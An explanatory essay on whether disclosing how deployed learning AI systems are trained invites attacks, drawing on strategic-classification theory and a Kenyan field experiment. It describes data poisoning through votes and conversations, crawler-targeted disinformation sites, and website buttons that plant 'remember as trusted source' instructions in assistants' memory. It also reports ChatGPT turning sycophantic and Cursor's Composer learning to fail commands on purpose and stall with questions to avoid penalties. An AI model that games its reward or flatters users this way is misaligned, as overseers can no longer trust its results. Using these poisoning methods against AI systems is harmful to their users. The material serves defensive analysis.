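# Does disclosing how a deployed AI system learns invite attacks on it?

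## What there is to disclose about a learning system, and who might exploit it

Many AI systems keep changing after release because the companies that run them feed the public's votes, clicks, conversations and web pages back into them. If a company explains how this works, it helps people use the system well and hold the company accountable, but it may also help people who want to corrupt the system.

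Microsoft put a chatbot called Tay on Twitter in March 2016. According to Eticas Foundation, its profile carried the line "The more you talk the smarter Tay gets". Ordinary users could learn from this that their conversations would shape the bot, and anyone who wanted to see a Microsoft product post something vile could infer that it might be worth trying. Within a day Tay was posting racist messages, and Microsoft shut it down. It is hard to establish whether the profile line contributed to this, and the role of disclosure is similarly uncertain in many later cases.

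### How a deployed system keeps learning

A learning channel is any route by which outsiders' behaviour or content changes a system already in use. Channels differ mainly in how long the change takes and how many people it affects.

The fastest channels work within hours. Tab, a feature of the AI code editor Cursor, suggests a programmer's next edit. According to Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, the company trains Tab on whether programmers accept or ignore its suggestions, and needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next step. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that Cursor trains Composer, its model for longer coding tasks, in much the same way and can release a new version as often as every five hours.

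Periodic retraining is slower. The company logs what users do and trains a later version on the log. OpenAI did this with ChatGPT in April 2025, when it added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes as a reward signal, a score the model is trained to raise. The new version flattered people and endorsed their doubts and anger, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the problem partly to the votes and partly to other changes in the same update. Ordinary users had tended to vote for answers that agreed with them, and the account mentions no attacker.

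A deliberate attacker could use the same route, at least in the laboratory. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, found that one ordinary user of a small language model could change what it told everyone, using only prompts and votes. Conversations alone can do similar damage. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers talked abusively to a chatbot, and it became abusive itself after an update drew on those dialogues. Both are cases of data poisoning, which means planting data or feedback so that a system trained on it behaves as the attacker wants.

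An outsider can also influence a model at an earlier stage, when a company scrapes the web for data to build its next model. This requires no account with the company, only pages that its crawlers will copy. The Pravda network, a group of more than 190 pro-Russian websites, published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently more for crawlers than for human readers. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a model for European languages, describes how the model's developers filter the network's sites out of their training data.

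Saved memory works on a smaller scale, changing only one user's answers and not the model. Assistants such as Microsoft 365 Copilot store facts about a user, along with standing instructions, and draw on them in later conversations. Microsoft (2026) found companies exploiting this through "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. The button opens the visitor's assistant with a pre-filled prompt that asks for a summary but also instructs the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source.

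### Retrieval and echoing

People often report that an AI system has learned something when it has only retrieved it, meaning that it searched the web after someone asked a question and built its answer from what it found. In early 2026 the BBC reporter Thomas Germain published a page on his own site that ranked him first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* reports that Gemini and ChatGPT were repeating the claim within 24 hours and stopped soon after the publicity. The security expert Bruce Schneier titled his blog post on the prank *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026), and Gizmodo also described companies feeding scraped pages into the model. But a day is far too short to train a new model on a page and release it in a public chatbot, while web search easily explains the speed. The difference matters for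 repair, because an operator can remove a bad page from its search results at once but may need to retrain a model that was trained on it.

The same confusion appears in discussion of the Pravda network. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported in March 2025 that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers, and it spoke of "grooming" the models. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) put 13 prompts to four chatbots, repeatedly and from two countries, and got 416 answers. Only 5% supported a false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site. Those citations almost always came in reply to a narrow question that mainstream outlets had not covered. All four chatbots had built-in web search, and the researchers left it to each chatbot whether to use it, according to the study's *Additional methodological details appendix* (2025).

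Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the searches had run into data voids, topics on which reliable pages are scarce. That seems the likelier explanation, but the sample is small, and planted training text might also have its greatest effect on obscure topics, where a model has little other training text. The term "LLM grooming" can obscure the difference between the two explanations, because Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, uses it for attempts to exploit data voids, which is partly a matter of search.

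Echoing is simpler still, because the bot repeats a user's words without changing in any way. Reuters' *Microsoft's AI Twitter bot goes dark after racist, sexist tweets* (2016) said Tay "parroted back" what users wrote to it, which on its own would not be evidence of learning. A rough test for learning is to have a stranger open a new conversation with web search turned off. If the odd behaviour persists, the trained model has probably changed.

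### What an operator can reveal

Anyone who calls for transparency has to specify what should be disclosed and to whom, as de Laat (2017) argues in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data*. For a system that learns from the public, there are roughly five things to disclose, listed here from least to most specific.

The mildest disclosure is that the system learns from the public at all. Tay's profile disclosed this. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, a public archive of AI failures, Microsoft also stored anonymised conversations for up to a year to improve the service. Knowing this, users can think about what they type, and regulators can ask about the records. Researchers learn that their tests may alter the system. Attackers learn that they have a way in, though a thumbs-up button would have revealed that too.

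A more specific disclosure names the signals a system learns from. Cursor's engineers say that their system learns from accepted and rejected suggestions, and OpenAI has said the same of thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. Users then know that their votes can affect training. Researchers can predict side effects such as flattery, and regulators can ask whether a signal is sensible to train on. Attackers can also avoid wasting effort on behaviour that the system doesn't learn from.

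The danger of disclosing a signal depends on what the signal measures. De Laat points out that if a restaurant site publishes its criteria, owners will serve better food, since the ratings are about the food. If a tax office publishes its warning signs, evaders avoid those signs and go on evading. This is gaming, which means changing one's behaviour or content to get a better decision without having the quality that the system is meant to measure. Restaurant owners can also buy fake reviews, and de Laat concedes that review sites have to police this whatever they publish.

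A developer can also disclose how the signals are weighted and when the model is updated. In an example for Tab from Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, the reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and zero for showing nothing. If a programmer will accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25. The model therefore learns to show a suggestion only when it has more than a 25% chance of acceptance.

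An attacker could use that arithmetic. To make Tab drop a good suggestion, a group would have to push rejections above three for every acceptance. Tab is updated every couple of hours, so the group could see the same day whether this was working. However, Jackson and colleagues add that the real reward is more complicated and accounts for the size of the suggestion, among other things, and they did not publish the formula they use.

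Weights are very useful to researchers and regulators, but most users have no use for them unless their income depends on them, as a seller's might. OpenAI believes that its April 2025 changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. An outsider who had seen the weights before and after might have spotted this in advance, but OpenAI admits that it said too little about the changes in its release notes.

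Disclosing how the operator detects manipulation is riskier, because a cheat who knows the test can practise evading it. It can still be the right choice. Microsoft published ready-made searches for AI-assistant links containing words such as "remember" and "trusted source". Security teams at other companies can run these searches immediately, but marketers can also read them and choose other words. Honest users flagged by mistake need to know something about the test to object, and regulators need that information to find out how often such mistakes happen.

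Known weaknesses are the most specific thing an operator can publish. Cursor's engineers described two in Composer. They had been discarding examples in which the model issued a broken command, so the model learned to issue one on purpose when it was likely to fail, to avoid the penalty. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions. Both flaws arose in training without any help from outsiders, and the engineers published each with its fix, which left an attacker little to exploit. Other researchers could check their own systems for the same mistakes. Microsoft had a less complete fix when it described the summary buttons, since it was still adding protections and most major assistants accept prompts from links. But Microsoft also told users how to inspect and delete what their assistant had saved.

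### Who attacks, and with what

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks on learning systems, covers attackers' goals, capabilities and knowledge. Disclosure adds directly to their knowledge. It doesn't give them capabilities such as money or accounts, and it affects goals only by giving someone an idea.

Profit is the best-documented motive. Over 60 days, Microsoft found 50 different memory prompts from 31 real businesses, in fields including health and finance. These businesses needed hardly any resources because free tools generate the buttons. The tools' makers advertise them as a growth hack. Attackers seeking political influence can have far more resources. The Pravda network has the money and content for millions of articles, and Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) relays a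 warning from the American Sunlight Project, a research group, that the network appeared to be aimed at chatbots rather than at persuading people.

Other people attack out of mischief, which takes free accounts and a few spare hours, or in protest. An artist who objects to scraping might plant poisoned images where crawlers will find them. Protesters often want the operator to notice, whereas a company that has planted a recommendation wants it to go unnoticed.

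The resources an attacker needs depend on the channel through which the system learns. Where votes count, an attacker needs many accounts. Attackers therefore create Sybil accounts, which appear to belong to independent users but are controlled by one person. Where crawlers collect text, an attacker needs content rather than accounts. An attacker with money can buy either. Finding out by trial and error what the operator hasn't published takes time, so disclosure probably helps attackers with little time the most.

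### What disclosure changes

The attention effect is the change in how many people try to attack a system because someone publicised it. The information effect is the change in how often an attempt succeeds because the attacker knows how the system works. The repair effect works against these two, and is the reduction in harm when disclosure lets outsiders find flaws or pushes the operator to fix them.

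The attention and information effects multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people attack a system each month and 10% succeed. The operator publishes its signals, the number of attackers doubles, and the success rate rises to 15%. Successful attacks rise from 10 to 30 a month. If researchers then use the same publication to find the underlying flaw, and the fix cuts the success rate to 4%, the total drops to 8, below the original 10.

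Any of these effects may be close to zero, and publicity about strong defences could even deter attackers. The information effect will be small wherever attackers can learn the same thing through trial and error. The law professor Peter Swire's model of when disclosure helps security accounts for this with a variable, L, for how much an attacker learns from each attack (Shostack + Friends Blog, *Swire on Disclosure*, 2004). De Laat notes that outsiders can partly reverse-engineer even a completely opaque system, though the work is slow and yields limited information.

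The Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should not depend on secrecy and should be able to fall into enemy hands without trouble. In its modern form, Kerckhoffs's principle is that a system should stay secure when everything about it is public except the key, a small secret that can be replaced. An army can quickly issue new keys, but not a new cipher machine for every unit. Most cryptographers disapprove of relying on attackers' ignorance of how a defence works, which is called security through obscurity. Swire (2004), in *New paper on Security and Obscurity*, compared their view with the military slogan that loose lips sink ships, and asked how disclosure could both improve security and harm it.

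Kerckhoffs's principle does not fit learning systems well. A cipher shuts out everyone who lacks the key, but a system that learns from public votes has to accept votes from strangers, and a dishonest thumbs-up is the same click as an honest one. The nearest thing to a key is whatever the operator can change easily, such as the score at which a detector flags an account. The broad design, including the fact that votes count, is much harder to change or hide. De Laat nevertheless defends some secrecy. He would disclose the indicators a model relies on to oversight bodies but not to the public, as long as people can manipulate them. Google has argued similarly for keeping its search ranking secret.

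### Why the order of events proves little

Tay's profile appeared before the attack and could have caused it, but there are several other possible explanations. A famous company had launched a novel chatbot on a site full of pranksters, who might have attacked it whatever the profile said and might have found out what worked within minutes by experimenting. In *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), Microsoft attributed the episode to a coordinated attack on a vulnerability that it did not describe, so outsiders can't tell from its account whether the weakness lay in the learning at all.

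Often an attack or failure prompts the disclosure, rather than the reverse. Microsoft published its detection searches because it had already seen the attacks, and OpenAI explained its reward signals because an update had gone wrong. A widely used system also attracts both demands for openness and people who want to abuse it, so disclosure and attacks can occur together without one causing the other. Publication also prompts researchers and journalists to look for attacks, and they may find ones that had been going on for months, which raises the number of known attacks even if the actual number has not risen.

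Comparing the same system with and without the disclosure, over the same period, would settle the matter. An operator could publish its rules for some randomly chosen communities or products and not for others, then count attempted and successful attacks separately, looking equally hard for attacks in both groups. Randomising over individual users would work badly, because one attacker who reads the rules can post them for everyone else. Where nobody has run such an experiment, a staggered release is the best alternative. If one country gets the explanation in March and another in September, and attacks jump in each country after its release, the pattern is unlikely to be due to chance.

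The kinds of attacks that follow a disclosure are also evidence of whether attackers used it. If the publicity only attracted more attackers, there should be more attacks of the old kinds, succeeding about as often as before. If attackers used the information, their methods should shift towards the signal or weakness the operator described, and people who had read the description should do better than people who had not.

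## What theory predicts about secrecy and disclosure

Hardly any operators have run a randomised comparison of disclosure and secrecy, and much of the argument about disclosure therefore rests on theory. Economists, computer scientists and lawyers have all modelled the choice, and they reach different answers mainly because they assume different things about attackers.

### Expected harm

The expected harm from attacks is the number of attempts, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the average damage from a success. Timing also matters, because attackers can use a disclosure immediately, while repairs take longer.

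Suppose that a shopping site faces 200 attempts a month to plant fake recommendations, that 5% succeed, and that each success costs customers $1,000. The harm is $10,000 a month. The site then publishes a description of how its recommender learns. Attempts rise to 300 a month and the success rate rises to 10%, so the harm triples to $30,000 a month. But a researcher who reads the published description finds a flaw, and after the site fixes it, only 2% of the 300 attempts succeed, cutting the harm to $6,000 a month.

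If the fix takes one month, the year's total is $30,000 plus 11 × $6,000, or $96,000, and disclosure has paid off. If it takes four months, the total is $168,000, and the site would have done better to keep quiet. The break-even point is two months. If the site can't fix the weakness because it is part of the basic design, the total is $360,000.

These calculations assume that attackers never improve while the site keeps its secret. If they would reach the 10% success rate through trial and error after six months anyway, a year of secrecy costs $180,000, and disclosure is the better choice even with the four-month repair.

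### Attackers who can try again

*A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (Swire, 2004) sorts cases by how much disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. How quickly attackers learn on their own is central to the model. In Swire's standard case, open-source software, disclosure helps defenders a lot and attackers little, while for a military base the reverse is true. Where both sides gain a lot, which he calls information sharing, it makes sense to look for a way to tell only defenders. Where neither gains much, the information is effectively in the public domain already.

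An earlier draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001), explains the difference between bases and software using the example of a pit covered in leaves. The first trespasser may well fall in, but the second will walk around it, and so will anyone the first one warns. Secrecy therefore protects best against a first attack, but most computer systems face repeated attacks that take little effort, from people who can share what they learn. A defender can restore some of the surprise by filling in old pits and digging new ones at random. A hidden camera also stays useful for longer than a pit, because intruders can walk past it many times without noticing it.

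A system that learns from votes can visibly reject a fake vote, which reveals the defence to the attacker and lets him try something else. It can also accept the vote and silently ignore it, in which case the attacker learns much less, at least until he checks whether the recommendations have changed. So there is a better case for hiding how a detector works than for hiding which signals count, since users can often see those signals for themselves. The security writer behind Shostack + Friends Blog objected that how much attackers learn is harder to estimate than Swire allowed, and that defenders who guess too low make bad decisions. Swire agreed in a comment that it is often hard to estimate.

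In 2002 the Cambridge security engineer Ross Anderson argued that under ideal conditions openness helps attackers and defenders equally. His argument relies on a pattern found in testing large programs with many obscure bugs, where the expected time to the next failure grows in proportion to the testing already done. Suppose publishing the code makes bugs four times easier for everyone to find. Defenders who test for 1,000 hours get the benefit of 4,000, so the remaining bugs are four times harder to find. But attackers also search four times as efficiently, so they need as long as before to find one. Anderson treated this result as a baseline. The equality no longer holds when, for example, a company is slow to issue patches or one side puts in far more effort.

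The symmetry also holds only if defenders can fix the flaws they find. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) treats this as central for AI research, along with whether attackers would have made the same discovery on their own. It concludes that disclosing software flaws often favours defence, but that nobody can assume the same for AI. That seems right for learning systems in particular, because they take votes from strangers and an operator can't patch that.

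### Rules that allow for gaming

Sometimes an operator can choose a rule that still works when everyone knows it. Strategic classification is the study of decision rules applied to people who change their behaviour in response. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that notices that children from homes with many books do well. If the school admits pupils on that basis, parents can buy large numbers of books that nobody reads.

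The model is a game with two moves. The decision-maker publishes a rule, and then each person may alter what the decision-maker sees, at a cost. Acceptance is worth 1 to the person and rejection −1, so anyone facing rejection will bear a cost of up to 2 to avoid it. The decision-maker wants to judge people correctly by what they were like before altering anything.

Suppose a lender's applicants will repay if their true score is at least 50, and anyone can inflate their score by up to ten points before the effort outweighs the benefit. If the lender publishes a pass mark of 50, everyone with a true score of 40 or more gets a loan, including some who won't repay. If it publishes a pass mark of 60, applicants with true scores of at least 50 can pass and nobody below 50 can, so the lender approves everyone who will repay and no one else. However, deserving applicants with true scores between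 50 and 60 have to inflate them to get loans they should have got anyway.

In real populations some people are much better at gaming than others. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) includes this difference in a model with a linear rule, which multiplies each feature of a person by a weight and adds up the results. With a single feature of weight β, a person whose natural behaviour is x can raise it to x′ and gain βx′ from the rule. The model subtracts ½C(x′ − x)² from this gain for the effort of faking, where C measures how hard the feature is to fake. Raising x′ further adds β per unit to the gain and C(x′ − x) per unit to the effort, so the person stops when these are equal, at x′ = x + β/C. With several features, x and β become lists of numbers, C becomes a matrix, and the formula becomes x + C⁻¹β. People fake a feature more if it carries more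 weight, and less if it is hard to fake.

To see what this means for the choice of weights, suppose a review site wants to estimate each reviewer's reliability from two features, "helpful" votes and verified purchases. As long as nobody games the site, reliability is exactly 2 × votes + 1 × purchases. Both features are scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and they are unrelated to each other. Half of the reviewers never game the site. For the other half, votes are easy to fake (C = 0.5) and purchases are hard to fake (C = 5).

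Suppose the site publishes the weights 2 and 1. The gamers add 2/0.5 = 4 units of votes and 1/5 = 0.2 units of purchases, which raises their scores by 2 × 4 + 1 × 0.2 = 8.2. The site can subtract the average rise of 4.1 from everyone, but gamers then score 4.1 too high and honest reviewers 4.1 too low, so the average squared error is about 16.8. If the site had ignored both features and treated all reviewers as average, the error would have been 5.

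Now suppose the site publishes weights of 0.8 for votes and 0.9 for purchases. The gamers add 1.6 units of votes and 0.18 of purchases, and gain 1.44 points. After the site subtracts the average, every score is off by 0.72, which contributes about 0.52 to the squared error. The lower weights also waste genuine information, which adds 1.2² + 0.1², or 1.45. The total is about 2, close to the lowest possible for any published linear rule here. Purchases get the larger weight even though votes are the better predictor, because votes lose most of their value once people know that they count.

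If the site could keep the original weights secret, its error would be zero. The cost of transparency is the accuracy a rule loses when the people it judges learn it. Björkegren and colleagues measured this loss in a field experiment in Kenya. For the site, the loss is 16.8 with the naive weights and about 0.5 with the careful ones. The careful weights have another 1.45 of error that would remain even if nobody knew them. The loss comes entirely from differences in how well people game the rule. If all reviewers gamed it equally well, subtracting the average would remove the whole error, though everyone would still have wasted some effort.

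To set the careful weights, the site must know how hard each feature is to fake. Most companies don't try to find out. They keep the rule secret and retrain it on recent data, which Björkegren and colleagues call the industry approach. Suppose the review site does this and reviewers work out the new weights after every update. The weight on votes falls from 2 to about 0.4 after the first round of gaming. Reviewers then gain little from gaming votes, so votes become informative again. The next update raises the weight to 1.7, and the one after that cuts it to 0.5. In a three-feature simulation in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, retraining on all past data came close to a stable rule only after more than a thousand announced rules, and retraining only on the latest round never settled.

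Even an operator that starts with the right weights will be tempted to change them. With weights of 0.8 and 0.9 there is little gaming, and a new analysis of the data would suggest raising the weight on votes to about 1.2, which would bring back more gaming. Frankel and Kartik, in *Improving Information*, find that a designer who can commit to a rule should put less weight on manipulable data than the current data seem to justify. A system that retrains itself every few hours makes no such commitment. Publishing the weights might help an operator keep one, since outsiders would notice a change.

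Finding the best rule can also be hard. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method for cases where the cost of faking depends in a simple way on where a person starts and ends up, such as the price of the extra books. For costs in general, they prove that even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that stays fast on all large cases. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the difficulty to finding rules that are only locally best, meaning that no small change would improve them. Both hardness results concern the worst case. On real data about review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, Hardt and colleagues' method beat a standard classifier even when there was only a little gaming and their estimates of spammers' costs were off.

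### When secrecy makes decisions worse

*Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) shows how hiding a rule designed to withstand gaming can backfire. The lender's pass mark of 60 worked only because deserving applicants knew they had to reach it. Suppose the lender keeps the mark secret, and applicants infer from their friends' results that it is 59. Those with true scores between 50 and 59 inflate them to 59 and fail. Those between 59 and 60 think they are safe, do nothing, and also fail. The one-point error denies a loan to every deserving applicant with a true score between 50 and 60. Guessing too high does less damage. If applicants believe the mark is 61, most of this group inflate their scores to 61 and pass, and only those between 50 and 51 give up.

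Ghalme and colleagues define the price of opacity as the error rate when people respond to their guess about the rule, minus the error rate when they respond to the rule itself. If the price is positive, the operator would judge people more accurately by publishing the rule. They prove that the price must be positive if the share of people whose result would change if they knew the rule is more than twice the published rule's error rate.

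In the paper's simulations with an artificial population, secrecy raised the error rate by around 50 percentage points when each person had seen only a few earlier decisions. The increase levelled off at about 30 points, even though people's guesses about the rule were by then very accurate. With 20,222 loan records from the lending platform Prosper, the increase was about 9 points when applicants had seen few decisions and still about 4 when they had seen 4,096. When applicants had few decisions to learn from, roughly half of the deserving ones missed out on a loan they would have got under a published rule. People with few contacts on the platform had less information and did worst.

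No Prosper applicants actually gamed the rule; the researchers calculated how they would have responded. A more basic limitation is that Ghalme and colleagues compare publishing a gaming-proof rule with hiding that same rule. A lender could instead hide the ordinary pass mark of 50, and if nobody guessed it, the lender would also make no mistakes. On the Prosper data, the gaming-proof rule did about as well when published as an ordinary rule did when nobody gamed. The result is therefore a strong argument against raising the pass mark to allow for gaming and then hiding it, but a weaker argument against secrecy when applicants can't work out the rule. In some cases the "price of opacity" is also negative, meaning that hiding the rule leads to fewer errors than publishing it.

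*Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) also reaches a result that favours disclosure, but for a different reason, which is that people respond by improving themselves. In its model, a firm wants to hire talented workers but can't observe talent directly. It can see whether applicants are educated, and education raises their output and is easier for talented people to get. The firm also uses a trait that is correlated with talent but doesn't affect output and takes almost no effort to fake. While the firm keeps the trait secret, applicants can't guess which of many possible traits it is. Once the firm publishes it, everyone fakes it and it becomes useless.

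The firm can gain from this, as in the following example, whose numbers are invented but fit the model's assumptions. Out of 100 applicants, 50 are talented. A talented worker produces 16, an untalented one produces nothing, education adds 4 to either one's output, and the wage is 10. Education costs talented applicants 6 and the others 12. Of the talented applicants, 70% have the secret trait, as do 30% of the others.

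When the firm keeps the trait secret, no applicant gets educated. Talented applicants have a 70% chance of the job, worth 7 on average, while an educated applicant who was certain of the job would net only 10 − 6 = 4. The firm hires the 35 talented and 15 untalented applicants who have the trait, and earns 35 × 16 − 50 × 10 = 60. When the firm publishes the trait, talented applicants need another way to stand out, so they get educated, which costs too much for the others. The firm then hires only the 50 talented applicants and earns 50 × (20 − 10) = 500. The share of applicants it judges correctly rises from 70% to 100%.

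Transparency leaves all the applicants worse off. Talented ones now net 4 instead of 7, and untalented ones, who used to get the job 30% of the time, get nothing. Wang and colleagues find that in most cases where the firm prefers transparency, applicants prefer secrecy, which weakens the case for demanding openness on the applicants' behalf. Transparency doesn't always help the firm either. If education cost the untalented only 8, everyone would get educated and the firm could no longer tell them apart. It would still earn 200 from hiring them all, because education makes them more productive. But if education also added only 2.2 to output, the firm would earn 20, less than under secrecy.

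The firm gains from openness in this model only because applicants can respond by acquiring something it wants. Users of some learning systems can respond in a similar way. If a forum explains that it promotes answers readers later confirm as correct, some contributors may check their answers more carefully. But someone trying to make a chatbot abusive has no similar way to improve.

### Which disclosures people can exploit

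The legal scholars Cofone and Strandburg, in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, argue that governments and companies cite the threat of gaming far too readily. A tool that advises parole boards, for example, might use records as a proxy for facts about a prisoner, use those facts to predict rearrest, and treat rearrest as a proxy for violent crime, which is what the board cares about. Prisoners can't influence the choice of rearrest as the target, so the board can safely publish it and let the public debate whether it is a good one. Prisoners usually can't break into the databases either, but they can change their own behaviour to alter the facts the tool relies on.

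Even then, disclosure is harmful only under fairly narrow conditions. A person must be able to change the relevant behaviour and find the change worthwhile, and often has to change several things together because the formula combines many of them. The disclosure must also reveal something that wasn't obvious. Finally, the change must leave the person no more deserving than before. A borrower who starts paying debts on time to improve a credit score, by contrast, has probably become a better borrower. Cofone and Strandburg therefore recommend partial disclosure, which would often mean publishing the list of features but not the weights, since people who don't know how the features combine will find them hard to exploit.

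This argument is persuasive for parole and mortgages, but several of its premises fail for systems that learn from the public. Voters and reviewers create the input data themselves. Cofone and Strandburg also doubt that people can overwhelm a system with decoys, because they think it would be too expensive. Their example is a drug ring that sends out crowds of innocent travellers who match the police profile. With free accounts, decoys may cost very little. More importantly, they assume that the people being judged can't influence the formula, but data poisoning works by changing it. Hiding the weights may not help much. The gamers on the review site wouldn't need to know that votes carry a weight of 2, since they could see that votes are easy to cast and that more votes help.

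Operators can also have reasons for secrecy unrelated to attackers. In a 2001 draft, Swire predicts that companies with monopoly power will hide more about their systems than is good for society, and his later *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* treats protecting trade secrets from rivals as a separate motive. An operator that warns that disclosure would invite gaming may be right, but outsiders should ask which feature people would fake and what they would have to spend or give up to do so.

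### Limiting influence instead of hiding the rule

Resnick and Sami (2007), in *The influence limiter*, proposed a recommender whose protection does not depend on what attackers know. It predicts how much a user will like an item by taking in other people's ratings one at a time. Every account has a reputation, which caps how far its rating can move the prediction. When the user later rates the item, the system raises the reputation of accounts that moved the prediction closer to the user's rating and lowers the reputation of those that moved it further away. The idea borrows from prediction markets, which reward or punish people for the changes they make to a shared forecast, as Resnick and Sami point out in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*.

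New accounts start with very little reputation. An account loses reputation whenever it does harm, and can earn more only by improving predictions. A group of accounts therefore can't do more net damage than the total reputation it started with. If each new account starts with 0.001, then 1,000 fake accounts can do at most 1 unit of net damage, roughly the damage from one badly wrong prediction. The proof covers attackers who know the whole algorithm, so publishing it doesn't help them exceed this limit.

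This also limits honest newcomers, because the system cannot distinguish them from fakes and ignores most of what they contribute at first. Suppose that every useful rating doubles an account's reputation. An honest user who starts at 0.001 then needs ten useful ratings to reach full influence, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. To withstand a million fake accounts, the operator would have to start everyone at 0.000001, and newcomers would need 20. A summary by IGERT, a US graduate training programme, reports that Resnick and Sami later proved that such a loss is unavoidable. In the worst case, any recommender that can withstand n fake raters has to discard about log n units of information from each genuine one. Large systems benefit from this slow growth, since a thousandfold increase in attackers only doubles the number of ratings a newcomer needs in this example. But on a site where most people rate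 three things and leave, most users would never reach full influence.

Others have sought similar guarantees. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* describes a protocol that limits the damage from each malicious user and works for several groups of honest users at once, even if their tastes conflict. In *PORE*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023) propose provable robustness as a way to end the back-and-forth between attackers who inject fake users into recommenders and defenders who try to detect them. Community Notes, X's crowd-written fact-checking system, also requires new accounts to earn some of their influence.

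The influence limiter fits Kerckhoffs's principle better than any other method discussed here, but it needs a trustworthy later judgment to check earlier ratings against. A film recommender gets one when the user watches the film and rates it. A chatbot that trains on thumbs-up votes often has nothing more reliable than the votes themselves to check them against. The operator also has to decide in advance how many fake accounts to allow for. If accounts are free and attackers know the limit, they can exceed it.

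### What the models leave out

In the models of strategic classification, people always want a better decision about themselves. Borrowers and job applicants do, as do businesses that want a chatbot to recommend them. But the people who taught Tay to post racist messages gained nothing from Microsoft except a reaction. Their reward came from an audience, so Microsoft could not have reduced it by adjusting a weight. It is also unclear what difficulty would have put them off, since for some of them the effort was probably part of the fun.

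These models also take the number of people as given. The lender's applicants exist before it publishes anything, and the model covers only how they respond. Strategic classification, the price of opacity and Wang and colleagues' hiring game therefore include no attention effect. Anyone who uses these results to argue that a chatbot company can safely explain its training needs a separate estimate of how many new attackers the explanation would attract.

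People in the models mostly act alone, so crowds are a further problem. Ghalme and colleagues let applicants learn from their friends' results, but in a crowd one person can find a trick and thousands can use it the same evening. The influence limiter is vulnerable in a different way, since its guarantee counts users' past help against the harm they do now. A large group of long-standing users with full influence could use all of it against one target on one day. The bound would not prevent this, because it would still hold over the group's whole history.

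Finally, most of the models give the operator one move and the public one reply. In a system that keeps learning, the public's reply becomes data for the next version, and an attacker can plan for that. On the review site, retraining cut the weight on votes from 2 to about 0.4 after a round of gaming. If the gamers then stopped buying votes for one round, votes would look trustworthy again and the next update would raise the weight back to about 2. The gamers could then start buying again.

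## Controlled experiments that vary what people or attackers know

Models of strategic classification assume that people respond perfectly to whatever they know, but real people may misread a formula or decide that the reward isn't worth the trouble. To measure the harm from transparency, researchers have to show a rule to a randomly chosen group, hide it from the rest, and then use it for decisions that people in both groups care about. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight ran such an experiment in Kenya (*Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, 2025). Experiments on attackers who plant false data are mostly simulations, in which researchers play the attacker and decide how much the attacker knows.

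### The Kenya experiment

Phone apps in Kenya make small loans based on how applicants use their phones, and around the time of the experiment 27% of adults had such a loan outstanding. Borrowers therefore have a reason to learn which phone habits help them get a loan. Björkegren and colleagues cite a news story about a swindler who studied one lender's approvals for several months with 30 SIM cards, worked out the secret rule, and took $30,000 in a day. Financial regulations kept the researchers from making real loans, so they built an app that paid people according to its predictions about them.

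The app, Smart Sensing, ran in the background on the phones of 1,557 adults recruited by the Busara Center, a research organisation in Nairobi. It recorded more than 1,000 features of their behaviour, including calls, texts, battery level and wifi use. Every Wednesday participants could opt in to a new challenge, and a week later they were paid through mobile money. In the main part of the experiment they could earn 50 to 1,000 shillings (about $0.50 to $10) a week.

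The first 19 weeks supplied the training data. In some weeks participants earned the same whatever they did, which showed how they naturally used their phones. In others, the app offered a random amount for one behaviour, such as 12 shillings for each incoming call. The researchers used the responses to estimate how hard each behaviour was to fake, which their model calls C. C was about 0.035 for sending a text, 0.48 for making a call and 1.11 for receiving one, since a person can't receive a call without someone else's help. Participants at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found faking twice as easy as those at the 10th.

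The main test then ran from November 2019 to January 2020. The app offered people up to 1,000 shillings if it predicted from their phone use that they had a high income. Other challenges rewarded people for seeming intelligent, married or good with technology. The researchers independently randomised the prediction rule and what participants knew about it. The rule was either a standard one, fitted to natural behaviour, or a gaming-aware one that allowed for how people would respond. In the opaque condition, participants learned only the goal and the maximum reward. In the transparent condition, they also saw the formula in plain language, with sliders that calculated the payment for any number of calls and texts. Nobody who had seen the formula for a trait later received an opaque challenge for the same trait.

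For income, the standard rule started at 301 shillings, added 0.625 for each call made and 0.065 for each text received, and subtracted 0.395 for each text sent. The gaming-aware rule left the weight on calls almost unchanged but cut the penalty on sent texts to 0.107, because texts are easy to manipulate. It also gave no weight to received texts and put a small penalty on evening texts. By the model's formula for faking, weight divided by C, a typical person under the standard rule should send about 11 fewer texts (0.395/0.035) and make one extra call, gaining about 5 shillings. Under the gaming-aware rule, the gain is about 1 shilling.

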